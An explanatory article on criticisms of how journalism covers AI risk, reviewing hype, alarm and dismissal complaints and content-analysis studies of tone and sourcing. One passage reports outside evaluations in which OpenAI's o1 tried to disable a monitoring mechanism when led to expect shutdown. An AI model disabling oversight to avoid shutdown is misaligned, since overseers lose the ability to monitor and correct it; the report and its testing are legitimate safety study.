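# How journalism covers AI risk: criticisms, evidence and effects

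## What are journalists accused of getting wrong about AI risk?

News organisations have reported extensively on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Few readers can examine an AI system for themselves, so their idea of those dangers depends heavily on what reporters tell them. Academics, technologists, campaigners and other journalists have complained that the reporting is misleading, but they disagree about how. Some think it promotes the technology, others that it frightens people about it, and others that it dismisses what the technology can do.

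The dangers fall roughly into three groups. The first is present harms, the damage that AI systems already do. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a shop's security video.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. The technology columnist Casey Newton gives an example in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, from December 2024. Amazon's chief security officer had described a rise in attempted cyberattacks from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months, and had linked it to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. (The count does not show how many of the attempts actually involved AI.)

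Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems, and its worst outcome would be human extinction. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a warning by six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to be developed over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, and they list loss of control as one of the problems.

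The groups overlap, since voice-cloning fraud is misuse and is also happening now. More importantly, nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence the way a reporter can check an arrest against police records. Most of the dispute over coverage is about the forecasts.

### Enthusiasm without analysis

In 2017, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton gave this complaint its best-known label in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, a post on Approximately Correct, a blog Lipton had founded. Lipton mainly blamed commercial incentives. Public interest in machine learning had outgrown the supply of people able to explain it, and writers could profit from the gap. When Lipton blogged for the data-science site KDnuggets, articles about deep learning drew roughly ten times as many readers as other articles. Lipton accused journalists of failing to separate real technology from fiction, exaggerating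 how closely neural networks resemble brains, and offering expert opinions without the expertise. Lipton feared that voters and politicians who did not understand the software would be unable to regulate it sensibly.

Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, made a broader criticism in May 2024, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Most of the research Nielsen reviewed suggested that industry leads the coverage, which repeats claims about AI's present and future abilities at face value. In one British study from the same institute, nearly 60% of articles were prompted by a company's product, initiative or announcement. Computer scientists in private firms had complained to Nielsen of the opposite problem, relentlessly negative stories obsessed with killer robots. Most of the research predates ChatGPT, as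 Nielsen acknowledged, and early work on British headlines about generative AI found a mix of promise and warnings.

Lipton used the phrase "sensationalised crap" to describe what had happened to a single story, about some Facebook chatbots. Nielsen's essay wrongly presents it as Lipton's description of media coverage of AI in general, although Lipton's general opinion was not much kinder. The phrase comes from a Guardian article that *The unhinged discourse around AI* excerpts.

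Academics made similar criticisms of the first months of ChatGPT coverage. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Columbia Journalism Review in 2023 that reporters tended to follow "what the companies say this technology is going to do". This is usually called hype, which *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) describes as a wave of rising expectations, often followed by disappointment. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, asked in a remark quoted by Nielsen why the same news organisations hype AI in every boom "without even looking into their archives".

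### What the archive holds: the Perceptron, 1958

On 8 July 1958 the New York Times printed a wire story headlined "New Navy Device Learns By Doing". It opened by reporting that the US Navy had revealed the "embryo" of a computer that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to Visionary Marketing's *Perceptron* (2024), the story said the first such machine would cost $100,000 and take about a year to build. Five days later the Times ran another headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

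The reporters had seen an ordinary IBM 704 computer simulating a design by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After about fifty trials, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

Rosenblatt (1958) explained the design that same summer in the magazine of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Light-sensitive points connect at random to a layer of "association units". Half of these units push the output towards one answer and half towards the other, and the half with the stronger total signal determines the output. Every unit that fires gains strength, but those on the winning side gain it faster, so a similar image is more likely to produce the same answer next time. During training, the experimenter forces the right answer. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units on each side, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly name a familiar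 shape with probability 0.92 and an unfamiliar one with probability 0.85.

That is a real result about learning, but it is far from walking and talking. Without an experimenter, this basic version drifted into giving the same answer to everything. Rosenblatt had a proof that a modified version would sort its surroundings into meaningful classes unaided, but simulations of that version were unfinished and the physical machine was still being built.

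For the rest, reporters passed on what Rosenblatt and the funder expected, and consulted nobody else. Rosenblatt's own article opens by announcing the imminent birth of a machine that perceives and identifies its surroundings without human training. Rosenblatt also spoke of brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line and "be conscious of their existence", according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*. Reporters also missed the caution on the last page of the article, where Rosenblatt wrote that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future".

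The Perceptron coverage fits the complaint that journalists are too enthusiastic about AI well, but much larger neural networks now do several things on Rosenblatt's list of eventual uses. They read handwriting, obey spoken commands and translate speech between languages. A reporter who had dismissed the Perceptron as science fiction would have judged that machine correctly but underestimated the line of research.

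### Alarm that hides present harms

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies how the media discuss technology, criticizes what she calls the "AI panic". Her Freethink article, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, starts with TIME magazine's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted. She attributes such coverage partly to reader interest. A Guardian writer reported that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case counterpart, and a Financial Times essay on "God-like AI" was, according to its author, the site's most-read story on the day it appeared.

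The rest of her explanation is that reporters quote warnings of extinction without describing the movements and donors behind them. Many of the people who give these warnings belong to two overlapping movements: rationalism, which grew up around online forums devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to wherever it does the most good. A few very rich donors have paid for much of their work on AI. She wants reporters to ask who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning, and who pays for the work.

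The claim that alarm also hides other harms is a separate one, and that essay barely makes it, though Nielsen credits Weiss-Blatt with the view that extinction stories divert attention from discrimination, inequality and the environmental impact of AI. Felix Simon, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, told Columbia Journalism Review that sensational coverage "leads us away from more pressing questions", among them bias, climate impact and newsrooms' dependence on technology companies. Lennard (2026) makes the same charge in its headline, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

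The weak form of the thesis is that extinction gets more coverage than it deserves relative to present harms, which researchers can check by counting stories. The strong form is that extinction stories reduce coverage of present harms such as discrimination. The weak form could be true without the strong one, because the total amount of AI news is not fixed and both kinds of story can increase together.

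These critics also disagree about who benefits from this coverage. Weiss-Blatt thinks it is a movement that wants to stop companies from building AI. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, blames the companies, arguing that they talked the press into doomsday stories for their own purposes. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, links the movement to the companies, arguing that journalists keep giving a platform to members of a movement that, according to Torres, helped start the race to superintelligence.

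### Dismissal of advanced AI

Shakeel Hashim edits the AI publication Transformer and runs grants at Tarbell, an organisation that funds AI reporting. In *The media reckons with AGI*, written at the end of 2024, Hashim claimed that most journalists meet any mention of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "an eyeroll and a scoff". AGI means AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. According to Hashim, newsrooms usually think executives invented the idea to sell products. Hashim replies that the people building AI are sincere, and that researchers outside the companies, such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, also take the possibility seriously.

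The essay relies on a comparison with climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that human activity was warming the planet, and for decades afterwards reporters balanced scientists' views against those of deniers. The comparison is useful as a warning about the harm delay can do, but it is weaker as an argument about evidence, because Hansen had temperature records and AGI forecasts have nothing so direct behind them. Hashim concedes that the forecasters "could be wrong" and that earlier ones were. He argues only that newsrooms should consider whether the forecasts might be right before laughing at them, which seems hard to dispute.

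Several columnists argue that people underestimate AI. Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote that events in AI are "bigger than most people understand". Columbia Journalism Review read such columns as a call for attention, aimed especially at other progressive journalists and policymakers. Mounk's *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* criticizes people who dismiss the technology with a slogan about "stochastic parrots".

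Newton's essay is the most detailed statement of this criticism, though it targets critics on social media and in newsletters more than news reporters. It sorts critics into those who think AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is real and dangerous, and accuses the first camp of focusing on what AI does badly while engineers improve the best it can do. Its main example is the psychologist Gary Marcus, who published prompts that OpenAI's earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed on. GPT-4 answered the same prompts correctly when others tried them. Marcus replied that companies often train new models on the exact examples that critics have published, so the models still fail on slight variations. That is a fair objection to those prompts, but it cannot explain progress on tasks that no critic had published.

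Newton also worried about what sceptics would overlook. When OpenAI released its model o1, it published tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which the model tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in 5% of the runs where the testers had led it to expect a shutdown. A reader who sees the release only as a cynical product launch would miss that result. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, answered that the two camps leave out an obvious position: "AI is real, but the hype is manufactured."

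Neglect can also come from a shortage of reporters. *The Case for Journalism on AI* cites Hashim's estimate that about 20 journalists worldwide cover AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. Hashim's job is to fund more AI journalists, and the numbers must depend on what counts as full-time, so they are best treated as a rough impression.

### Where the complaints contradict one another

Each complaint implies something about what a researcher would find in a pile of news stories.

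| | If reporters are too enthusiastic | If reporters are too alarmed | If reporters are too dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | People who build, sell or fund the product | People who warn of extinction, with no word on their backers | Sceptics, or nobody, because the story never ran |
| Which risks appear | Few of any kind | Extinction, far more than present harms | Present harms and product failures; loss of control as science fiction |
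| What happens to a forecast of human-level AI | The reporter repeats it | The reporter dramatises it | The reporter calls it marketing |

The bottom row is the difficult one for reporters. Suppose the head of an AI company predicts human-level AI within two years. Nielsen's criticism applies if the reporter repeats the prediction without questioning it. Weiss-Blatt's applies if the reporter plays up the danger and leaves out who shares the fear and who funds them. Hashim's applies if the reporter buries the prediction or labels it a sales pitch. An article could satisfy all three critics by giving the evidence for and against the prediction and saying who gains from it, but that takes time and knowledge, which newsrooms are short of.

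The criticisms that the press is alarmist about extinction and that it dismisses the risk seem to conflict, partly because they date from different periods. Weiss-Blatt's best examples of alarm come from 2023, while Hashim wrote about dismissal at the end of 2024, and Weiss-Blatt later observed that the mood had shifted from threat to opportunity. The rest of the conflict may arise because prominent coverage is not always serious coverage. If a magazine puts the end of humanity on its cover but doesn't examine how it would happen, both critics could cite that issue as evidence.

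Critics who accuse journalists of hyping AI and those who accuse them of dismissing it disagree about whether AI will change society. Lewis and colleagues describe research which found that journalists at leading newspapers in the United States, Brazil and the Netherlands did not fundamentally question the assumption that it will. Critics of hype see this as a failure of scrutiny, while Hashim would see it as the one thing those newspapers got right. Studying news coverage cannot settle which view is correct.

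Enthusiasm and alarm are less distinct than the table suggests. Lipton's post attacked both product hype and talk of the "Singularity" (a predicted moment of runaway technological change), and its example of truly bad journalism was a Vanity Fair article on Elon Musk and an AI apocalypse. On this view, utopian and doomsday stories both credit the software with powers it lacks.

### Agenda-setting and framing

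All of these critics assume that coverage affects what people think. Communication researchers separate two ways in which it might.

Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which issues people consider important, rather than on their opinions about those issues. The founding study is Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which problems the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political news in the newspapers, magazines and television bulletins those voters used. They then compared the emphasis the news gave each main issue, such as foreign policy or law and order, with how often voters named it. The correlation was 0.967 for major news items and 0.979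 for minor ones, where 1 would be an exact match.

Those numbers are weaker evidence than they look because they compare totals across a handful of issues, not the reading and opinions of individual voters. They also don't show whether the news influenced voters, editors responded to their readers, or both responded to events. Shanto Iyengar and colleagues tested the direction of influence in the early 1980s by showing people secretly edited newscasts over several days. Viewers came to rate the problems in the added stories as more important. The distraction thesis combines an agenda-setting claim with a further claim that a rise in concern about one AI risk lowers concern about the others.

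Framing means selecting some aspects of an event over others, which suggests to readers how to judge it. In Robert Entman's widely used 1993 account, a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Axios headlined the Kokotajlo story as a warning that "calls for slowing race to superintelligence", which presents speed as the problem and delay as the remedy. Another editor could have led with former insiders turning against their industry, or with the danger of falling behind China, without changing any fact in the article.

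### Content analysis

Researchers use content analysis to find out which complaint best describes the news. Trained coders, or more recently a language model, sort a sample of articles by fixed rules so that researchers can count features of the coverage. The headline and opening sentence of the 1958 Perceptron story show how this works.

A codebook might begin with the topic, which here is "new capability". The coder labels the source of the main claim an "invested source" because the Navy was paying for the research. The article mentions no present harm, misuse or loss of control, so the risk code is "none". It includes no independent expert either. The claim about walking and talking is coded "forecast" because the Navy expects these abilities but has not shown them.

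Tone is harder to code. One coder writes "enthusiastic" because the rest of the headline describes a machine that will "grow wiser", while another writes "alarming" because the military would have a self-reproducing, conscious machine. The codebook has to settle this in advance, for example by having coders judge only the evaluative words in the text, not their own feelings about the outcome. Under that rule, the passage is "enthusiastic" because it contains no warning.

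To see whether the rules work, two coders sort the same articles separately and compare results. The percentage on which they agree is a poor measure, because people who mostly choose the same popular category will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of articles on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Suppose two coders sort 100 articles into "enthusiastic" and "not enthusiastic". They agree on 82 of them, and each uses "enthusiastic" 79 times. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 67 articles ($0.79^2 + 0.21^2 \approx 0.67$), so kappa is about 0.46. Many researchers use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which also works with more than two coders and with missing codes. Klaus Krippendorff advised looking for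 0.8 or more and drawing no conclusions below about 0.67. By that standard, 82% agreement is too low here, and the researchers should rewrite the rule for tone and start again. They can use the same method to compare a language model's codes with those of human coders.

Even perfect agreement between coders shows only that they read the text the same way. Two people could code the Perceptron story identically without learning that the computer in the demonstration could only tell left from right.

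## Is news coverage of AI enthusiastic or critical?

Most researchers who analyzed AI news from the years before ChatGPT found that it leaned positive. Findings for the years since vary widely, mainly because researchers examined different material. The tone appears alarmed in British headlines from 2023 but fairly positive in Danish trade magazines from 2025.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

*Media representations of artificial intelligence* (Brause, Zeng, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 studies. Overall, coverage treated AI largely as an economic story and was mostly positive about it.

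*Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), a paper about German public opinion, cites three studies that found positive coverage of AI, two that found ambivalent coverage, and none that found journalists portrayed AI as particularly negative. Companies, especially the largest technology firms, were the most prominent actors in several countries, and campaign groups rarely appeared. The tally of studies is uncertain, because the paper counts a 2019 study of American newspapers by Chuan and colleagues as ambivalent, whereas *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from the German internet research institute CAIS, lists it as positive.

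In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) analysed 3,098 articles that the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo published between January 2010 and May 2021. Software grouped articles that shared distinctive words, such as "car", "driving" and "vehicle", and the researchers named the 14 resulting groups. To check the grouping, two people coded 210 articles by hand and agreed with the software 90% of the time.

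"Economic" only loosely describes what they found. Articles about business, consumer products, driverless vehicles and jobs made up 23% of the total, fewer than those about research or about culture and society. Economics featured more in the benefits journalists named, which were often efficiency, productivity or money. Articles about governance grew from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and the overall tone became more critical over the decade.

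The software started with a list of positive and negative words and measured each article's tone by how closely its other words resembled them. The technology sites scored as slightly more favourable (Gizmodo averaged 0.32 and Wired 0.08) than the newspapers (the Guardian averaged −0.02 and the New York Times −0.15). These gaps are small compared with the variation within each outlet, where the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 1.2. The method also scores an article's vocabulary rather than its opinion of AI, so a favourable report on software that detects tumours could score lower because it mentions cancer.

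### Three American newspapers, 2021–2022

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) uses a much smaller, hand-coded sample of 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, each of which mentions AI in its title or first paragraph. Although the study was published in 2026, the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the last of them, so the study can't show how these newspapers covered it.

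Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, and their agreement generally exceeded 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha. For tone, they judged whether an article gave more prominence to AI's benefits or to its costs. "Costs" ranged from surveillance to software that worked badly. The students counted a possible harm the same as an actual one, unless the article called it unlikely.

Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles, costs in 37%, and neither in the rest. A minority of articles were entirely one-sided, with 18% mentioning only benefits and 15% only costs.

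The overall lead for benefits depends on one newspaper. Vicsek and colleagues give percentages for each paper, which convert into these numbers of articles:

| | Mainly costs | Neither | Mainly benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 24 | 10 | 14 | 48 |
| New York Times | 26 | 11 | 23 | 60 |
| Wall Street Journal | 27 | 15 | 58 | 100 |
| All three | 77 | 36 | 95 | 208 |
| Without the Journal | 50 | 21 | 37 | 108 |

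The Journal supplied almost half the sample and 58 of the 95 favourable articles. Without it, the order reverses:

$$\text{costs: } \frac{24+26}{48+60} = \frac{50}{108} \approx 46\% \qquad \text{benefits: } \frac{14+23}{48+60} = \frac{37}{108} \approx 34\%$$

Keeping the Journal but giving each paper equal weight is also reasonable, and produces 42% for benefits and 40% for costs, nearly a tie. So the headline result of 46% to 37% mostly reflects how many AI stories the Journal ran that year. The Journal's coverage was favourable, while the Post's was decidedly critical.

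Across all three newspapers, most articles contained neither grand promises about AI nor complaints that it had let people down, and the complaints were more common than the promises. The New York Times, for example, called IBM's Watson system a "sobering example" of technological hubris, and even the Wall Street Journal ran an article headlined "Tech Giants Pour Billions Into AI, but Hype Doesn't Always Match Reality". The promises often took up only a sentence or two and came from people in the industry with a stake in the product.

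Vicsek and colleagues define hype strictly, as extravagant language combined with a rise in the volume of coverage. The volume had peaked in 2019 and then dropped, so they conclude that AI was not in a hype phase. They admit that whether volume counts as rising depends on the period chosen for comparison, since there was still far more AI news than in the early 2010s.

This restraint may not have helped readers. The three newspapers focused on everyday products and small improvements. They hardly ever used terms such as "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", and usually did so to criticise them as unrealistic. In June 2022 the Journal reported researchers' view that it was time to "reset expectations". That was sensible advice about the marketing of the time, but it prepared readers poorly for the following year.

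### Who had a stake in the product

Vicsek and colleagues also checked whether articles quoted invested sources, meaning people who build, sell or receive funding to develop the AI product being discussed. Earlier researchers had mostly sorted sources by employer. The new definition also includes university professors describing systems from their own laboratories, who may be as enthusiastic as salespeople.

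Sourcing produced the widest gap in the study. Of the 52 articles that quoted only invested sources, 71% were mainly about benefits. The share was 46% among the 115 articles that also quoted other people, and 12% among the 41 that quoted no invested source or nobody at all. The 59-point gap between the highest and lowest figures is about twice the gap between the Journal and the Post.

The pattern is less clear when the same articles are sorted by the sources' occupations. Benefits dominated in 51% of articles that quoted someone from a company, not much higher than the 43% for articles that quoted an outside expert or engineer. Articles that quoted former employees, politicians or officials were much more critical. Only eight articles quoted activists, and seven of those were mainly about costs.

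The type of story probably explains part of the link between company sources and positive coverage, though the sources may also make a story more positive. A reporter sent to a product launch will quote the company and describe what the product does. A columnist worried about surveillance may quote nobody and would have been critical anyway. Vicsek and colleagues recorded which sources and which tone appeared together, so their figures don't show how much a story would change if the reporter consulted another source.

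Reporters don't have to adopt their sources' views. In 11 of the 52 articles that quoted only invested sources, AI's drawbacks still dominated, and a close reading showed that the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves. New York Times reporters did this most. Drawbacks dominated in 38% of their articles that quoted only invested sources, against 7% at the Journal. These percentages come from very few articles, but they suggest that coverage depends on a newspaper's habits as well as its sources.

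### After ChatGPT

Journalists linked AI more closely with dangers and risks after ChatGPT's release, according to *A Semi-Automated Narrative Analysis Through Frame Semantics* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). The study covered the six months before and after the release, using 5,846 articles from the most-visited English-language news publishers with free sites. It analysed the roles described in more than 49,000 sentences, such as whether AI was a tool someone used or the source of a danger. After the release, media attention rose tenfold, and experts and political leaders became more central to the discussion.

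Even if the proportion of worried articles had stayed the same, the tenfold rise in coverage would have exposed the public to about ten times as many of them.

British headlines from the following months were gloomier than any in the earlier research. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 headlines from January to May 2023 into themes they developed while reading. The largest theme, with 37% of headlines, was "impending danger". Another 26% explained what the technology was or did, and only a minority described helpful uses. Newspapers on the left and right used the danger theme in much the same way. There were five times as many headlines in May as in January.

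The "impending danger" category is broad, covering robots that will take people's jobs, an unnamed boss's warning of "significant harm", and human extinction. In one headline, Elon Musk warned of "annihilation" while talking about the launch of TruthGPT, an alternative to ChatGPT. A study of tone has to count that headline as alarm, but it also gave Musk free publicity for his own product. Nielsen's complaint that reporters take industry claims at face value applies to frightening claims as much as to cheerful ones.

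Some researchers found a more negative tone, but a 2023 preprint by Karanouh, cited by Vicsek and colleagues, argued that mainstream media coverage of ChatGPT was still mainly positive.

Magalhães and Smit, of the universities of Manchester and Groningen, doubted that "hype" was the right word for the coverage. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they examined the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. Fascination with systems like ChatGPT was easy to find, but the recurring idea in all three newspapers was what the researchers call "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI is certain to change everything and nobody knows how. The newspapers portrayed governments, companies, experts and citizens as struggling over the outcome, and their journalists compared AI to nuclear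 weapons or climate change.

Magalhães does not think this "lets journalists off the hook". He argues that newspapers served the interests of the big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist how those companies are introducing it. The finding that newspapers treated AI this way is useful even to someone who rejects that judgement, because counting positive and negative articles would not detect it. A journalist can write an entirely negative article without asking whether AI has to be built.

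### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

*Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026) looks only at coverage of AI in Danish companies. The three Danish journalists, on a fellowship at the Constructive Institute in Aarhus, searched a media archive for 2025, read 1,189 articles and kept the 498 that were relevant. They coded 47% of these as positive, 32% as neutral and 21% as negative, having already excluded press releases.

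The average again masks differences between types of outlet. In national news media, 38% of the articles were positive and 34% negative, compared with 54% and 11% in trade media. None of the articles in local papers were negative.

Tone also varied by subject. Of the articles about efficiency and finances, 72% were positive, whereas 78% of those about companies that use little or no AI were negative. But one headline in the second group, "Companies in Zealand are lagging behind on AI", criticises companies for not using more AI. Elsewhere, the researchers give "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry" as their example of negative coding, although the headline alone seems to favour robots. Articles about low use made up about a fifth of all the negative ones. Some contained real criticism or refusal of AI, but the 21% figure for negative coverage probably overstates how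 often Danish journalists found fault with the technology.

The coding was fairly rough. Vestergaard and colleagues judged tone from the headline and subheading only. When they first rated ten articles on a five-grade scale, all three of them agreed on just 25%. They agreed more often after cutting the scale to three grades, but they tested the new rules on the same ten articles, whose disagreements they had already discussed. To their credit, they report all of this and published the full dataset.

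The most recent large count comes from CARMA, a communications firm that measures media coverage for companies. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) evaluated 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. Positive coverage fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%. When articles mentioned either opportunities or risks, opportunities still led by 67% to 33%, down from 72% to 28%.

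Part of the change in tone came from events. War broke out between the United States and Iran, the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the pope condemned AI-directed warfare. Journalists also had lawsuits, faked images and job losses to report. More bad news involved AI, so the tone could darken even if editors were no more sceptical of it. Sanchis does describe journalists writing fewer stories about companies adopting AI and asking more often whether the adoption had delivered anything, which looks like scepticism.

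CARMA's clients are the companies whose coverage it measures, and the report ends with advice for their press offices. It gives the sample size but no coding rules or measure of agreement between coders. Chief executives make up almost half of all commentators in its summary but only 30% in its chart, where other senior executives make up another 25%. The drop in positive coverage is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages deserve less trust than those of Vicsek and colleagues.

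Sanchis also found that articles with comments from chief executives were the most positive, while articles with comments from journalists had the largest share of negative coverage. In the American newspapers of 2021 and 2022, articles quoting company sources also leaned positive. But about 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI concerned layoffs, and 52% of those articles were negative.

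*The Many Morals of AI* (October 2026) compares news stories about AI across world regions and finds that North American stories stress caution more than others do. But the difference shrinks considerably after accounting for the general sentiment of the news, and North American coverage is also more negative in articles that are not mainly about AI. An American reader who notices many grim AI stories may be noticing how negative American news is in general. Within North America, negative AI stories are concentrated in politics, law, and media and entertainment. The last category includes journalism, and journalists have reason to worry about their own jobs.

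### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement reflects which desk wrote the story. Business and trade journalists write for readers who want to know what a product does for a company, and they mostly report benefits. It is less clear how much of the difference in tone comes from a business focus and how much from politics. Vicsek and colleagues cite research by Yi and colleagues (2024) that found left-leaning outlets more critical of AI, and the Journal is both more focused on business and further to the right than the other two papers in the Vicsek sample. The Danish figures support the business explanation, since a trade magazine for farmers or car dealers has no obvious party line on AI. So do the scores for Wired and Gizmodo, which were more favourable to AI than the New York Times but are not conservative.

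Headlines are another possible cause, because editors write them to attract attention and may exaggerate what the article says. But headlines do not push the results in one direction. The British and Danish researchers both judged tone from headlines, and one group found mostly danger while the other found mostly opportunity. Headlines more likely exaggerate the angle a publication already prefers, such as fear in a general newspaper or growth in a trade magazine. Scoring the headlines and full texts of the same articles separately would settle the question, but none of these researchers did so.

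Vicsek and colleagues define "hype" as extravagantly positive expectations, which excludes an article predicting that AI will destroy humanity. Other scholars would call such an article "doomsday hype" because it credits the technology with enormous power, and Vicsek and colleagues recommend including doomsday hype in studies of the years after ChatGPT. Two people using different definitions could therefore read the same newspapers from 2023 and report that hype was rare or that it was everywhere. Researchers also cite the same 2018 British study for opposite complaints. Vicsek and colleagues cite it for the influence of business on the news, while Roe and Perkins cite it for sensational stories about existential threats.

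The period a study covers is the most important detail when citing this research, because a critic can find a respectable study to support almost any claim about tone by choosing the right year. The evidence for favourable coverage comes largely from before late 2022, and the strongest evidence for negative coverage comes from the first half of 2023. By 2025 favourable stories again outnumbered negative ones, at least in CARMA's worldwide sample and in Danish business news, but their lead narrowed in 2026.

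### The part of the charge that holds up

The claim that journalists promote AI is true of the trade press and, with some qualification, of the Wall Street Journal. It is not true of the New York Times or the Washington Post in 2021 and 2022, and it is even less true of British headlines in 2023.

It also fits a common type of article in otherwise critical newspapers. In a quarter of the stories that Vicsek and colleagues read, every person quoted had a stake in the product, and about seven in ten of those stories were mainly favourable. This is the best-supported version of the criticism that AI coverage is too enthusiastic. It concerns a reporting habit, which an editor can change, and it doesn't depend on deciding how positive AI news ought to be. But the figures come from three newspapers in a single year before ChatGPT, and CARMA's finding about chief executives is only a rough sign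 that the pattern has lasted.

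## Why do companies supply so much of the AI news?

A company can influence a news story by creating the event it covers, such as a product launch, and by providing the people who explain that event to the reporter. The second matters because articles that quote only sources with a stake in AI are mostly favourable, as Vicsek and colleagues found.

### Britain and Canada before ChatGPT

Nielsen's claim that company products, initiatives and announcements prompted nearly 60% of British AI articles comes from a 2018 Reuters Institute project. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed 760 articles that six mainstream British outlets published over eight months. They counted any product with AI in it, and Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) gives running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation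 as examples.

People from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, made up 33% of the distinct sources. That was six times the government's share and nearly twice that of academics, which the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* puts at about 17%. (The Oxford Martin School's press release misreports the 33% as a share of articles.)

Companies prompted most of the stories but made up only a third of the sources in them. A reporter can start from a product launch and still write a critical story that quotes mainly outsiders. Brennen and colleagues thought this seldom happened, because the outlets often repeated self-interested claims about AI's value and rarely mentioned the debates over its effects. Still, the 60% figure includes reports on phones and shoes, so it probably overstates how far companies led the more serious discussion of AI.

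A larger Canadian study, *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), reached similar conclusions by a different method. Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues used software to identify the topics and names in 7,244 articles from five publications between 2012 and 2021, and interviewed 14 journalists. Nearly 45% of the French-language articles ran in the business pages, but the English-language data did not record which pages articles ran on. One journalist estimated that reporters present new technology in a "wow" manner 90% of the time.

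The same few computer scientists appeared repeatedly in the coverage. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) report in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* that Yoshua Bengio's name appears nearly 500 times in 344 articles, which is less than 5% of the total. The critic mentioned most often, the physicist Stephen Hawking, appears 71 times. These counts include mentions in articles that didn't quote the person.

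Dandurand and colleagues regard Bengio and other leading researchers as interested parties because they have staked their careers on AI, and many also run businesses or hold posts in the bodies that distribute public research money. The newspapers gave little attention to the more than $1 billion that the Canadian government had committed to AI, and none of the 14 journalists questioned the close ties between universities, companies and the state. In *Freezing out* (2023), Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge argue that routine dealings between journalists, experts, entrepreneurs and governments dampen disputes over AI that remain active in research and policy.

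People with a stake in AI sometimes warn about it. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and warned that AI could destabilise democracy. Dandurand and colleagues reply that the letter also promoted "responsible AI", which they consider a vague and often self-serving idea. But if warnings count as promotion as well as praise, it is hard to see what an AI researcher could say about AI that would not count as promotion.

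### Whom reporters have quoted since ChatGPT

The most careful recent count comes from Germany. In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) examined 905 articles about ChatGPT and similar systems that ten newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. Software found the names, and a coder then classified each person quoted on the technology. The total was 1,247 appearances by about 860 people.

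Company representatives made up 30.1% of the total, scientists 29.8% and politicians 12%. But 54 of the scientists worked for organisations with an interest of their own, such as Google DeepMind. If all 54 are counted as company representatives, companies lead scientists by 34.4% to 25.5%. Lüders and colleagues urge caution about this second count because they couldn't confirm that all of those organisations were businesses.

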